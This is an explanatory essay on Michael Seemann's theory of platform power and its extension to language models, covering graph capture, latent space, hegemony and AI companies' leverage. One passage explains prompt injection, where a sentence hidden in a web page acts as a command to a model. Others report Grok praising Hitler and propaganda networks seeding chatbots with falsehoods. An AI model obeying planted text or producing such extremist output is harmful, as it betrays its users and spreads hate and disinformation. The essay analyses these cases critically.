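# Michael Seemann on Platform Power and the Politics of AI

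## Seemann's career and his theory of platform power

Michael Seemann, known online as mspro, is a German media theorist and blogger who writes about power in digital networks. Since 2010 he has studied two sides of one problem: how people and institutions lose control over information once it is digital, and how a few companies gain control by running the systems through which everybody else communicates. He calls these systems platforms. Familiar examples are search engines, app stores, social networks and operating systems, but his definition is much broader. In recent years he has applied the theory to generative AI, software that produces text, images or program code on request.

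Seemann started his blog ctrl+verlust in 2010. Its name is a pun on the control key and *Kontrollverlust*, German for loss of control. His first book, *Das Neue Spiel* (The New Game), followed in 2014. He took his doctorate at the University of Tübingen under the media scholar Bernhard Pörksen. His theory of platform power is in his second book, *Die Macht der Plattformen* (The Power of Platforms, 2021), in which he credits Pörksen with getting him to begin the work. The publisher, Ch. Links, issued it under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and share the text if they name the author and leave it unaltered.

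Much of his current writing appears in *Krasse Links*, a German-language newsletter. (*Krass* is slang for extreme, and *links* means both hyperlinks and left.) Each issue opens with a mock-solemn greeting made of that issue's catchwords, then works through articles, podcasts and videos. Seemann quotes them at length, usually in the original English, and adds comments, often in his own notation for risk and dependence. Readers have to distinguish his claims from those he quotes. For example, *Krasse Links No 94*, from late November 2026, takes its account of how companies train current models on checkable answers from the writer Eryk Salvaggio, but the comparison with Alan Turing's halting problem is Seemann's own.

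Readers fund Seemann's newsletter by standing order. He reported €525.21 for October 2026, against the €1,500 he says he needs. In April he had reported €573.71 for March in *Warum wir abhängiger sind als wir denken*, a post that pairs a podcast interview with issue 83. The newsletter is openly partisan. In *Krasse Links No 94*, he attacks the leadership of Die Linke, Germany's left-wing party, for excluding a politician from its parliamentary group in a dispute over Israel and Palestine, and predicts that the decision will probably destroy the party.

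### Loss of control

Seemann traces his interest in platforms to the spring of 2000, when a fellow student showed him Napster. The software indexed the music files on each user's computer and uploaded the index to a central server. Anyone could search the combined index, click on a song and copy it directly from a stranger's hard disk. The record companies lost control of their product, but Napster gained a new kind of control because every search ran through its server. Seemann treats the loss and the gain as one event, and he bases most of his later theory on this idea.

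The loss spread from music to film studios, publishers and taxi firms. From 2010 it reached governments, first through WikiLeaks and then through protesters in Tunisia and Egypt who could gather crowds faster than the regimes had prepared for. In his account, this happens because digital files can be copied without loss of quality, companies and states record more and more of the world, and, most important for AI, the tools for querying stored data keep improving.

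In older databases, whoever stored a record had to file it under a category, which determined how others could find it. The relational database, which the computer scientist Edgar F. Codd proposed in 1970, keeps data in plain tables and orders it only when someone makes a query, or request for data. Seemann gives the example of a hotel. One table lists the guests with their wake-up calls and breakfast wishes, another lists the rooms with their size and fittings, and a table of bookings links the two. The hotel built the tables to put telephone calls through to the right room, but they can also show whether guests in the expensive rooms get up early, which no guest ever told the hotel. In *Das Neue Spiel*, Seemann called this the emancipation of the query.

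If the meaning of data depends on questions that nobody has asked yet, people who agree to hand it over can't know what they are agreeing to, and guarding the database doesn't help much. This is a worse problem for privacy than the leaks Seemann lists, which include hacked databases and the US National Security Agency's tapping of the platforms, disclosed by Edward Snowden. He also notes how odd it is that people now look to platforms, such as Apple with its encryption, to repair what platforms did.

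Seemann's thesis partly anticipates AI models trained on blog posts, books and photographs that people published for other reasons, and he draws part of the link himself. He wrote in 2021 that the emancipation of the query continues in big data, machine learning and artificial intelligence, and that we lose control over what data can reveal at all. AI, he says, is nothing other than a query system. His example is speech recognition, in which the system picks out patterns in a recording (pitches, pauses), then patterns within those (syllables, words), then grammar, and each step selects from the results of the one before. That machine recognises things, while one that writes new text out of other people's old text goes a step further. Applying the thesis to the second kind is reasonable, but Seemann doesn't do so in that passage, which appeared eighteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

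Equating AI with queries outright also seems too strong. The hotel's database returns what somebody stored, or a combination of it, while a language model returns sentences that nobody entered. Seemann formally defines a query as a cascade of selections, of any complexity, that generates unexpected connections in a many-dimensional search space. This definition is loose enough to cover both, which has helped the idea age well but also makes it hard to test.

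### What counts as a platform

Seemann reaches the definition in his 2021 book by revising an earlier one in steps. He starts from the theorist Nick Srnicek, who describes platforms as digital infrastructures that let two or more groups interact. People can interact without any infrastructure, though, so Seemann argues that the real service must be helping them choose, as when Uber shows which of the world's drivers are nearby. Schools and prisons also steer who meets whom, but towards planned results, so he adds that a platform has to make *unplanned* connections easier. It does this by settling some things in advance, either for everyone through a standard, such as the shared layout of Facebook profiles, or for one person through an algorithm, such as the one that recommends YouTube videos. A standard that nobody uses is not yet a platform, because people have to expect it to be there.

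Seemann ends up defining a platform as an expected preselection of potential connections that makes unexpected, actual connections more likely. This definition covers Facebook and Windows, but also power sockets, A4 paper, Greenwich time, languages, customs and the flat-topped mounds on which early modern gunners placed their cannon, which is where the word comes from. A concept this broad can't by itself explain why Facebook is powerful, so the explanation has to come from the distinctions he adds afterwards.

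Another objection to the word comes from the communication scholar Tarleton Gillespie, who argued in 2010 that technology companies call themselves platforms to look like neutral go-betweens and escape responsibility for what happens on their services. Anyone who adopts the term uncritically helps them do this. Seemann reports the objection but keeps the word, arguing that definitions need to be useful rather than correct, and that this one still explains a lot if one says exactly what one means by it. That seems a fair answer on neutrality, since he puts the operator's control at the centre of his classification, but the term is still too broad.

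The classification is based on two levels of control. Level I is control over which connections are possible, such as who may join, which plugs fit, and how a search ranks its results. Level II is control over the connections people actually make, such as forcing an advertisement into someone's feed or secretly hiding a user's posts.

An interface platform, such as a power grid or an operating system, gives its owner some Level I control and little more. Thomas Edison held the patent on the light bulb and forbade people to run it on his rival George Westinghouse's alternating current, but he could not stop customers who did it anyway. An owner can lose even Level I control. IBM opened its personal computer to outside programmers in the early 1980s, and within a year Compaq had legally rebuilt the layer of software that connected programs to the machine. IBM became one of many suppliers of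 a computer it had designed. Microsoft sold the operating system to nearly all of them and, in Seemann's reading, was the real winner.

Protocol platforms are shared rules that let independent systems communicate, such as HTTP, which browsers use to request web pages from servers. They allow hardly any Level I control and no Level II control, so usually nobody can charge for them. Seemann classes languages as protocol platforms. He matches his two levels to the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's distinction between *langue*, the common stock of words and grammar, and *parole*, actual speech, and concludes that nobody has exclusive control over either.

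The remaining type is the service platform, such as Napster, Google, Facebook and Uber. Users register, the company's own servers handle each interaction, and the operator controls both levels. Large companies mix the types, but Seemann thinks the service platform has become the dominant form.

### Twitter, from open to closed

Twitter shows why the second level matters commercially. The service began as a tool for text messages, which is why posts were limited to 140 characters. Seemann describes it as radically open. Anyone could read posts without an account, Google indexed them all, and outside programmers could build on Twitter through its API, an interface that gives other software access to a service's data. They built statistics tools, rankings and personality tests, and when smartphones took over after 2007, they also built the phone apps. Twitter had no app of its own until 2010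 and at first didn't seem to need one.

Twitter's investors then wanted a return on their money. Facebook's advertising business had brought in more than half a billion dollars in 2009, and in 2010 Twitter introduced Promoted Tweets, advertisements that looked like ordinary posts apart from a label. But Twitter couldn't ensure that users saw them, because people also read Twitter through other companies' apps, such as Tweetbot and TweetDeck, whose makers could hide the advertisements or show their own. One start-up, UberMedia, bought such apps until they accounted for as much as a fifth of Twitter use.

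To regain control of its interface, Twitter bought a popular app, Tweetie, in 2010 and renamed it. From 2012 it required any outside app with more than 100,000 users to get special permission, and it added further restrictions in 2015 and 2018. By Seemann's account, Twitter reported its first profit in 2017. He infers a general rule that openness helps a service platform grow and then stops it from making money. He rejects the explanation that Twitter closed because smartphones are closed by nature, since the company would have needed Level II control on any device. The sequence fits his rule, but the first profit came five years after the 2012 restrictions and may have had other causes. He also admits he can't tell whether the closure slowed user growth.

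### Expectations and network power

Twitter could shut out the people who had helped to build it because its users stayed. In the middle part of the book, Seemann examines why users stay, beginning with the difficulty of getting people to coordinate at all. When central Baltimore burned in February 1904, fire brigades from Philadelphia, New York and Washington could not fit their hoses to the local hydrants. More than 1,500 buildings burned down, and national standards for fire equipment followed.

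He takes his explanation from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Two strangers with no shared language or manners have endless possible ways to act. Once one of them does something, both remember it. Next time each expects it, and each expects the other to expect it. In Luhmann's account, social structure consists of these "expectations of expectations". A railway gauge works the same way. Around 1825, English engineers based their gauge of 1,435 millimetres on the width of existing carriages, though nothing made that exact figure necessary. Train makers came to expect it, and other countries then laid the same gauge so they could use the trains. Once such a standard is in place, it becomes infrastructure for the next one. Seemann pictures platforms as a stack in which each layer is a solved coordination problem that the layer above builds on.

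One of his examples confuses this point. He presents the prisoner's dilemma, in which police question two suspects separately and tempt each to betray the other, as the classic coordination problem. But a prisoner gains by betraying her partner even if she is certain her partner will keep quiet. In Seemann's version, she serves one year instead of five. Shared expectations therefore can't keep the prisoners silent, and he has to add the Mafia's threat of murder to do that. Platforms mostly resemble the case of the firefighters with mismatched hoses, where shared expectations can solve the problem because everyone wants the hoses to match and nobody gains by breaking a standard once it exists.

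Network effects turn expectation into growth. A telephone becomes more useful as more people own one. Robert Metcalfe, who co-invented the Ethernet standard for linking computers, drew this as two lines around 1980, when his company was failing to sell very small networks. Costs rise in step with the number of devices, *n*, but the number of possible connections is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

so five devices allow ten connections and twelve allow 66. Below a certain size a network costs more than it is worth, and above it the value runs away from the cost. The economist W. Brian Arthur added that chance events can decide which of two competing standards gets ahead, after which the leader is locked in whether or not it is the better one.

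Seemann thinks investors in the dot-com boom of the late 1990s took these ideas too literally, and he corrects them in ways that matter for his own theory:

- Network effects are often indirect. JVC's VHS beat Sony's Betamax partly because JVC offered to make recorders and cassettes on behalf of its competitors, which filled one side of the market and drew in the other.
- They can be negative. A few abusive users can drive away many good ones, as Napster found in its chat rooms.
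- They are mostly local. WeChat and Facebook Messenger had roughly equal numbers of users, but for somebody with few contacts in China that equality is worthless.
- They don't depend on people. If a single developer had written every app in Apple's store, the store would be just as useful to its customers.

Seemann takes his account of how usefulness becomes power from the legal scholar David Singh Grewal, whose *Network Power* (2008) is about globalisation and hardly discusses the internet. Grewal distinguishes the qualities a standard has in itself from those it has only because others use it. Past a certain point the second kind outweighs the first, and people adopt the standard for good reasons but without much of a choice. He marks three thresholds. A standard is visible when people know of it as an option, unavoidable when refusing it puts them at a disadvantage, and universal when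 they no longer notice that it is a standard. The pressure is easiest to feel at the second threshold, which Seemann illustrates with WhatsApp. Nobody has to install it, but those who don't will miss much of what their friends arrange.

Grewal's point about freedom draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Serena Olsaretti. Daisy lives in a desert town. She is free to leave, but she would die in the desert, so she does not stay voluntarily. Wendy lives in a fenced town that she is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she has no wish to go. Users of a dominant platform are in Daisy's position, though leaving would harm them less.

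People produce this outcome through separate choices. Each person chooses under pressure from everyone who chose before and adds a little to the pressure on everyone who comes after. Early adopters therefore shape a standard far more than latecomers. The costs of switching are also uneven. When Britain began moving to metric units in 1965, both Britain and the countries already using them gained from easier trade, but only Britain had to pay for the change. Seemann connects this to hegemony, the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's word for dominance that rests more on shared common sense than on force. He argues that people adopt worldviews much as they adopt standards, and that a standard on its way from unavoidable to universal is becoming hegemonic.

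This lock-in is weaker than it may sound, as two of the book's own examples show. Flickr and the bookmarking site del.icio.us had users and momentum when the smartphone arrived, but both failed to become apps. Their network power protected them against rivals on the web but didn't help when the layer underneath them changed.

### Control regimes and graph capture

Seemann defines platform power as network power plus the means of control. Neither gives a platform power without the other. Strict rules have no effect on a platform that nobody uses, and Twitter in 2010 is an example of a platform that had users but lacked control. He calls the means of control "regimes" and counts six. A platform exercises Level I control through its infrastructure, access and query regimes, and Level II control through its interface, connection and graph regimes.

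The infrastructure regime is the least noticeable, consisting of categories and technical defaults that steer people even when nobody intends it. In the 1960s American engineers agreed on ASCII, a set of 128 characters suited to English. Later systems built on it, including the one that assigns names to websites, so for decades nobody could register a domain with an umlaut in it. Facebook made the same kind of power visible in 2014, when it added more than fifty gender options to its sign-up form and the press, rightly in Seemann's view, treated the change as a major event.

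How a platform controls access depends on its type. Microsoft could use only licences and the law against people who copied Windows, since the software was already on their machines, whereas Facebook can block an account. Seemann takes the distinction between property and access from Jesse Ribot and Nancy Peluso, who define property as the *right* to benefit from something and access as the *ability* to do so. Service platforms such as Facebook control that ability directly, so they seldom need to invoke property rights.

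That same ability led to Napster's downfall. The company's lawyers pointed to a 1984 ruling that Sony was not liable for what people taped on its video recorders. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel rejected the comparison in July 2000 because Sony had no control over a recorder once it had sold it, whereas Napster could search its own index for pirated songs and bar the users who offered them. Seemann reads her judgment as a court drawing the line between interface platforms and service platforms. He adds that a regime exists as soon as the means of control exist, whether or not the operator uses them.

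Platforms then compete for control of graphs, in the mathematical sense of points and the links between them. Here the points are people and the links are their dealings with one another. Seemann calls winning this competition *Graphnahme*, or graph capture, in which a company gains control of an existing web of interactions by mapping it into its own technical infrastructure. The term echoes *Landnahme*, the seizure of land, a central term for the jurist Carl Schmitt. The notes to an episode of the podcast Future Histories about the book list Schmitt among the references, along with Grewal and Gramsci.

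Seemann divides the strategies of capture into horizontal and vertical ones. His picture of stacked layers suggests that a company acts horizontally when it goes after connections on its own layer, and vertically when it uses its hold on one layer to take another. Napster's founders planned something like the horizontal strategy. An early strategy paper, probably by co-founder Sean Parker, proposed ignoring the record labels' threats, gathering as many listeners as possible and then using them to force the labels into a deal. Microsoft used the vertical strategy against the Netscape browser in the 1990s. It owned the layer below, Windows, and shipped its own browser with it free of charge, which took that browser to 96 per cent of the market by the early 2000s. Microsoft still failed to capture the web. Programmers used a function that Microsoft had added for its own office software to build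 a new generation of websites, and a free rival, Firefox, broke the dominance of Microsoft's browser.

Automation makes such captures more valuable. Telephone operators once connected callers by hand, then electromechanical switches did it, then databases, and at each stage users saw less of the choosing. The better a company's query systems become, the more it gains from having every user, product and piece of information in a single searchable space, because it can then rearrange them all at will. Seemann imagines this ending in a complete record of all possible connections, which would turn the world into one big Google. In 2021 he was thinking of people, goods and services, but he has since applied graph capture to language, which he had described as a platform that belongs to nobody.

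## How language models extend platform power to language

In April 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Seemann applied graph capture to language. He proposed a talk, *Die Graphnahme der Sprache* (The Graph Capture of Language), in which he claimed that ChatGPT had captured language itself. The claim is hard to judge on its own, because he explained what he thinks a model like ChatGPT contains only later, in a study for a trade-union foundation and in a magazine essay.

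### Latent space and the route through it

The study, *Künstliche Intelligenz, Large Language Models, ChatGPT und die Arbeitswelt der Zukunft* (2023), is a literature review for the Hans Böckler Foundation, which belongs to the German trade unions. According to the foundation's summary, Böckler Impuls' *Ein Job für die KI* (2023), a large language model extracts the patterns of language from huge amounts of text. It only predicts the next word, but that is enough to hold a conversation, follow instructions and solve puzzles. Seemann thought its tendency to invent facts and even sources probably followed from how it works.

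Most of the study is about jobs. Seemann expected AI to threaten the existence of some occupations, such as call-centre work, translation and editing gossip magazines. He thought it would change others, such as nursing and building, about as much as any new software would. The largest group, including teaching, management and the media, would survive but change radically. He also warned that employers could measure how carefully people word their emails or how many ideas they produce per page. He suggested that the unions tell employers that a company that buys AI services becomes more dependent on whoever sells them. In November 2026, in *Krasse Links No 93*, he wrote that translators and programmers still have jobs but now mostly correct what a machine has written.

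Seemann describes the inside of a language model in *Thicket of meanings*, an essay that the German magazine *Human* printed in a slightly shorter form in 2024. He starts with a dictionary, where looking up a word only leads to more words. The French philosopher Jacques Derrida thought all language was like this, a system of signs that refer to one another and never to a reality outside it. For Seemann, a language model contains a more complex version of this dictionary. Training measures how words occur together in millions of texts and gives each word, or part of a word, a position relative to all the others. Each position is a vector, a list of numbers that work like coordinates, and the space containing all these positions is called latent space. Words can be close together or far apart in many ways at once, including grammatically, legally, politically and aesthetically.

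His example is a piece of arithmetic:

king − man + woman ≈ queen

A toy version with two coordinates, one for royal rank and one for sex, shows how this works. Suppose *king* is at (1, 1), *man* at (0, 1) and *woman* at (0, −1). Subtracting *man* from *king* leaves (1, 0), and adding *woman* gives (1, −1), which is where *queen* should be. A real model has thousands of dimensions, and nobody labels them. Even so, a relation between words can appear as a direction in the space without any programmer putting it there, so that the step from *man* to *woman* also leads from *king* to *queen*.

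Ecker, Schwarz and Wilm (2024), in *Large Language Models*, trace the example to work by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues from 2013, long before ChatGPT. Schöch (2025) explains in *Grundlagen großer Sprachmodelle* that the older method, word2vec, gave each word one fixed vector, whereas in today's models the vector depends on the context. *King* can be a monarch, a chess piece or a surname, but word2vec gave all three the same vector. Svozil (2025), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models*, likewise says that context-dependent vectors help distinguish a word's different meanings. The sum is also less exact than it looks. Researchers normally exclude the three starting words from the answer, because otherwise the nearest word is often *king* again.

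Seemann is more interested in movement through the space than in the positions within it. In his reading of Derrida, meaning is an effect of moving from one point in the network to another, so reading, speaking and thinking are all forms of navigation. A model follows the user's prompt word by word, taking in the context as it goes, and then extends the path plausibly. More precisely, it uses the whole text so far to compute a probability for every possible next word, adds one word, and repeats the process. Some routes are more likely than others, and people who want to be understood keep to "the well-trodden paths". The metaphor works well, except that each word's position shifts with its context, so the map changes along the way.

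### Neither parrots nor sparks

Seemann uses this picture to try to avoid the argument over whether language models are intelligent. One side calls them "stochastic parrots" that string words together by probability and mean nothing by them. The term comes from a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Shmargaret Shmitchell, which Bajohr and Krajewski include in *Quellcodekritik*, their collection on the criticism of program code. The other side includes the Microsoft researchers who believed they had found "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, according to a book published by Matthes & Seitz Berlin.

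Seemann mostly agrees with those who call language models parrots. The machine moves from word to word by probability, he says, but human thought does much the same. He therefore places part of what we call intelligence in the language people share, outside both the brain and the data centre. He draws on Luhmann's idea of semantics as a society's stock of meaning, which also includes gestures, fashions and scientific experiments. Each of us is born into a small part of this stock and spends a lifetime extending it.

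Seemann rejects the claim that language models show "sparks" of general intelligence because he thinks there is a simpler explanation for their apparent reasoning. He argues that language models show that concepts, methods and theories follow rules, just as spelling and grammar do. The AI researcher François Chollet calls these larger patterns "programs", meaning commonly used sequences of statements that a model has generalised enough to apply to new material. Examples include interpreting a poem and doing algebra. Since people also run these programs, often without noticing, Seemann hopes that extracting and debating them could bring about a new enlightenment.

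He still sees a large difference between people and machines. He describes latent space as an imprint of human meaning, like a footprint, that lacks the emotional, social and material dimensions. He calls machine semantics broad and flat, and human semantics deep and narrow.

The weak point in Seemann's argument is his use of Derrida. He thinks that a model's ability to write sensible sentences from text alone seems to confirm that signs refer only to signs. But the people who wrote the training texts had seen ice melt, and this partly shaped their sentences about ice. A model can therefore inherit the effects of contact with the world without having had such contact itself. The theoretical dispute is still open. Slides by CorrelAid, *Grundlagen Generative Sprachmodelle und ihr Einsatz*, describe two positions, one that meaning needs a reference to something outside language and the other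 that it arises from relations between pieces of language. Schüle (2025), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, calls it controversial whether the models truly understand language.

Seemann's "simpler explanation" may not rival the world-model explanation either, since a set of general rules that correctly predicts what happens to ice in the sun is close to what other people mean by a world model. He also says that latent space contains every *possible* text as a route, so no achievement by a language model, not even a new mathematical proof, could count as evidence against his view.

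### The capture of language

*Die Graphnahme der Sprache* argues in three steps. The first comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that some utterances are actions, as when someone makes a promise by saying "I promise." Derrida and the philosopher Judith Butler developed this idea by arguing that such acts work because they repeat earlier ones, and that each repetition can change them slightly. Seemann concludes that people fight over hegemony mainly in everyday speech, by introducing terms and renewing them with each use. A newspaper takes part in such a fight in a small way when it chooses between "climate change" and "climate crisis."

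The second step is that language models automate speech acts. One machine can now produce speech that used to require a great many people, and Seemann thinks this will disrupt every aspect of cultural dominance. The third step is graph capture, which he says has now happened to language. He expected the effect to be large because companies were building the models into word processors, email programs, search engines and voice assistants. He compares the consequences for the struggle over hegemony to the effect of gunpowder on war.

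In 2021 Seemann classed languages as protocol platforms, over which nobody has exclusive control. A chatbot looks much more like a service platform. Its operator holds a map of the shared vocabulary and also handles each exchange on its own servers, so it has something like both levels of control. This argument puts the abstract's claim into the book's terms, and I think it's the strongest case for that claim.

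Still, a company that maps a language, unlike someone who seizes land, leaves everyone else free to use it. The operator has power only over what people write or read through its model. That power may be great, but it depends on how many people use the model, what they use it for, and how easily they could switch to another.

### Four predictions

The abstract ends with four predictions, which Seemann calls speculative. More than three years later, there is evidence on all four, but its quality varies.

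**Dominant ideas become more entrenched.** Models learn from existing text, so Seemann expected them to cement established ways of thinking and push deviant ones to the margins. In *Krasse Links No 75*, from the end of 2025, he supports this mainly with an essay by the AI researcher Deepak Varuvel Dennison. Dennison gives figures for Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 300 billion web pages and one of the largest sources of training text:

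| Language | Speakers | Share of Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|
| English | about 20% of people | 44% |
| Hindi | about 7.5% of people | 0.2% |
| Tamil | more than 86 million | 0.04% |

Dennison adds that models exaggerate whatever is already common. Suppose 60 per cent of texts about favourite foods mention pizza, 30 per cent pasta and 10 per cent biriyani. A model asked a hundred times for a favourite food may answer pizza more than 60 times and hardly ever biriyani. If its answers then end up on the web and in the next model's training data, the range of answers narrows further. Seemann, more harshly, calls the result a global impoverishment of meaning that reduces human knowledge to a sloppy JPEG of the internet.

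Dennison blames the exaggeration on training models to predict the most likely next word, but much of it comes after that training. A model that predicted as well as possible would give pizza exactly 60 per cent. Before drawing a word, the software can shift probability towards the most likely words with a setting called temperature, *T*. It raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales them to add up to one. At *T* = 0.5, the 60, 30 and 10 per cent become about 78, 20 and 2. Further training on the answers that human raters prefer can have a similar effect. The operator decides on both, so sameness is partly a matter of control, which fits Seemann's theory better than Dennison's explanation does.

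Seemann also quotes the abstract of *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), in which Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 real questions that have no single right answer. They found that a model repeats itself and that different companies' models give strikingly similar answers. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each, the answers fell into two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. This is good evidence that the output is uniform, but weaker evidence for Seemann's prediction, which was about *hegemonic* ideas and about society. These metaphors are not ideological, and the experiment did not measure how models affect what people think.

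The prediction that groups would fight openly over training data and guardrails has clearly come true. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It told US agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and it named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. The order covers only government purchases, but a company is unlikely to want to build a separate model for one customer, however large.

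*Krasse Links No 75* also describes a case that fits the underlying theory better than it fits any of the four predictions. According to a press report that Seemann quotes, staff at Texas A&M University used AI software to search course descriptions for words that might break new rules on teaching about race and gender. Administrators at Texas State University, a separate institution, suggested that lecturers use an AI writing assistant to revise their course descriptions and drop words such as "dismantling" and "decolonizing". "Combating Racism in Healthcare" was to become something like "Race and Public Health in America". The universities used ordinary software to police speech acts in bulk, and nobody had to change a model's training data or guardrails.

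Political groups are trying to manipulate models covertly, but how well it works is in dispute. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from Pravda, a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33 per cent of the time, and NewsGuard concluded that the network was flooding the web to influence AI models. Later that year Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots for *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and found the false claims in only 5 per cent of answers and references to Pravda sites in 8 per cent. These mostly came up on obscure questions about which reputable sources had published little. Both results depend heavily on the choice of questions. Neither shows that anybody altered a model, since a chatbot that searches the web can find a Pravda article and repeat it.

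There is a technical reason to expect more of this. In *Krasse Links No 94*, Seemann discusses an article in which Matthew Kirschenbaum describes language as an "attack surface" for software. A language model receives both its instructions and its material as text, so a sentence hidden in a web page can act as a command. Seemann traces the problem to Alan Turing's universal machine of 1936, which keeps its instructions on the same tape as its data. Engineers later found ways to separate the two, for example with the NX bit, which marks parts of a computer's memory as data that the processor must not run. But Seemann writes that language has no NX bit. Most such attacks aim to steal something or break a safeguard rather than to shift common sense, but propagandists can use the same weakness.

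**Openly political models have only moderate success.** Seemann argued that few people would find them useful. The obvious test is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk announced the project on 17 April 2023, the day after the date on Seemann's abstract. He called it TruthGPT at the time and presented it as an alternative to what he saw as politically correct AI. In July 2025, after xAI had instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised. Within a week the US Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million, and it made similar agreements with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

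The prediction is hard to judge on this evidence. Musk presents Grok as truthful rather than partisan, so it is debatable whether it is *explicitly* political. Many people also got Grok as part of X, which has kept much of its audience. Seemann argues in *Krasse Links No 92* that this is because the users who left scattered across Mastodon, Bluesky and Threads, so no rival built a large enough network. In 2023 he seems to have imagined political models competing on their own merits. He didn't consider that an owner might put one in front of an audience that was there for other reasons, although this is the vertical strategy from his own book.

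### Hegemony and agents in 2026

Since then Seemann has developed the theory mostly in his newsletter and in discussions of it. Recent issues have a companion podcast, a question-and-answer session on Twitch and, for paying listeners, a reading in a synthetic voice. He also spent two and a half hours on Moritz Flink's podcast *Gast mit Meinung*, discussing capitalism and society rather than language models.

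Seemann gives his fullest recent account of hegemony in *Krasse Links No 93*. He distinguishes material reality, the reality a person expects, and what that person expects others to expect. Hegemony works through the third. Anyone who uses a word is betting that the listener knows it. Someone who asks for a *Krapfen* in Hamburg or a *Berliner* in Munich loses that bet, though both words name the same doughnut. A view becomes hegemonic when so many people can assume that others hold it that competing views get little attention. It need not be true or even widely held. Schools treat Goethe's *Faust* as common knowledge because everyone assumes that everyone should know it, though Seemann says far more pupils have read *Twilight*.

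This makes the prediction about entrenched ideas more precise but harder to confirm. Chatbots' uniform answers would become hegemonic only if people came to assume that everyone else takes them for granted too, which Jiang and colleagues didn't test. Seemann also stresses that hegemonies are local, and that elites who spend their time on X regularly overestimate how right-wing everyone else is. People could likewise overestimate how widely a chatbot's opinions are shared.

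In the same issue, Seemann discusses an article on language models that the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote for *The Economist*. The article was paywalled, so he relies on Farrell's own summary. Farrell borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a person and dies with them, and intellect, which a community stores and passes on. Language models have turned this "House of Intellect" into a set of simplified floor plans. An AI agent is a model plus a "harness", an ordinary program that carries out the model's instructions and reports the results. The agent can quickly try one corridor after another until a mathematical proof checks out or a break-in succeeds.

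Seemann sees his own idea of routes in this, and quotes a passage from his essay that describes language as a house in which each of us knows only a few rooms. But he disagrees with Barzun about intelligence, which he considers an effect of intellect and therefore also social. He also insists that only humans can feel that a route was worth taking.

Seemann finds further support in vec2vec, a method by Jack Morris, Rishi Jha and colleagues that translates a document's vector from one model's space into another's. In the talk that Seemann discusses, Morris claims that models with the same kind of data and the same training goal converge on one universal space, even if their texts and designs differ. Seemann says this proves that human meaning has general structures that the technology alone can't explain. He sees these structures as a frozen record of how people have used words, not as eternal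 ideas in Plato's sense. "Proves" is too strong, because models trained on much the same web pages would probably also end up alike.

The finding complicates the idea of a capture, however. If the maps are so similar that one can be translated into another, no company has a map of language that its competitors lack. Any power an AI company has over language must come from elsewhere, such as its computers, its users or the rules it sets for its model's answers.

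## The power of AI companies and the laws meant to limit it

Seemann also argues more generally that a company has power over people when they depend on it and have no good alternative. He set this out in an essay on "platform mercantilism" for Heinritz and Sexl's collection *Die Materialität des Digitalen* (2024), and has since applied it to AI companies in his newsletter.

### Platform mercantilism

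Seemann takes this idea of power from the sociologist Richard Emerson, who wrote in 1962 that A's power over B is B's dependence on A. Seemann's example is two children who are each other's only playmates. When a third child moves in nearby and befriends the first, the second child needs the first more than he needs her. She can tell herself that she never much liked him, find another friend, get a new Lego set to make him want to play with her, or team up with the third child so that the first child loses his alternative.

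Companies make similar moves. Nike can replace any one supplier of cloth, plastic or laces, but the suppliers can't replace Nike, because international agreements protect its brand. The suppliers own the factories but have to give up their margins to stay in business. Seemann also cites Apple, which raised its iPhone revenue by 20 per cent in a saturated market while revenue fell at Foxconn, which makes the phones.

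Platforms do this without needing a brand or a patent. Replacing the whole graph of one's connections is much harder than switching from one Uber driver to another. Seemann describes network effects as aggregated dependencies, since people's need for one another becomes a need for the company that connects them. In his view, power now lies with whoever controls the "means of connection". A platform company controls access to the graph without having to own it, much as mercantilist states in early modern Europe controlled trade through tariffs, monopolies and sometimes force. Apple's 30 per cent App Store charge works like a tariff that other capitalists have to pay to reach their own customers.

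The comparison suits Apple better than it suits an AI company, for two reasons found in Seemann's closing pages. He writes that generative AI leads away from interaction between people and could in the long run make them less dependent on one another. A company can't collect these dependencies if its own product dissolves them. He also observes that the platform companies all depend on TSMC, the Taiwanese firm with a near-monopoly on making the most advanced chips, which it gained through research and factories, as an ordinary capitalist company would. AI companies depend on TSMC even more, because their models run on such chips. Emerson's idea still applies to AI companies, since it doesn't require a graph.

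### The fallback gap and Jensen Huang

In the newsletter, Seemann turns dependence into a quantity. Negotiators use the term BATNA, "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", for what each side will do if the talks fail. The fallback gap, which Seemann writes as K_F_ab or calls the BATNA spread, is the distance between someone's present path and that alternative:

fallback gap = value of the present path − value of the best alternative

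Suppose a firm gains €100,000 a year from an AI service after paying for it, and would gain €90,000 from a rival's service. The supplier can't raise its price by more than the €10,000 gap without losing the customer. If the rival closes and the firm has no other option, the gap grows to €100,000, although the service hasn't changed.

In *Krasse Links No 94*, Seemann uses one person as his case, Jensen Huang, the founder and chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Nvidia dismissed Huang over a personal scandal in autumn 2026. It took him back eleven days later after, according to Seemann, Donald Trump's government had intervened. Nvidia lost $1.1 trillion in market value when Huang left and gained $1 trillion when he returned.

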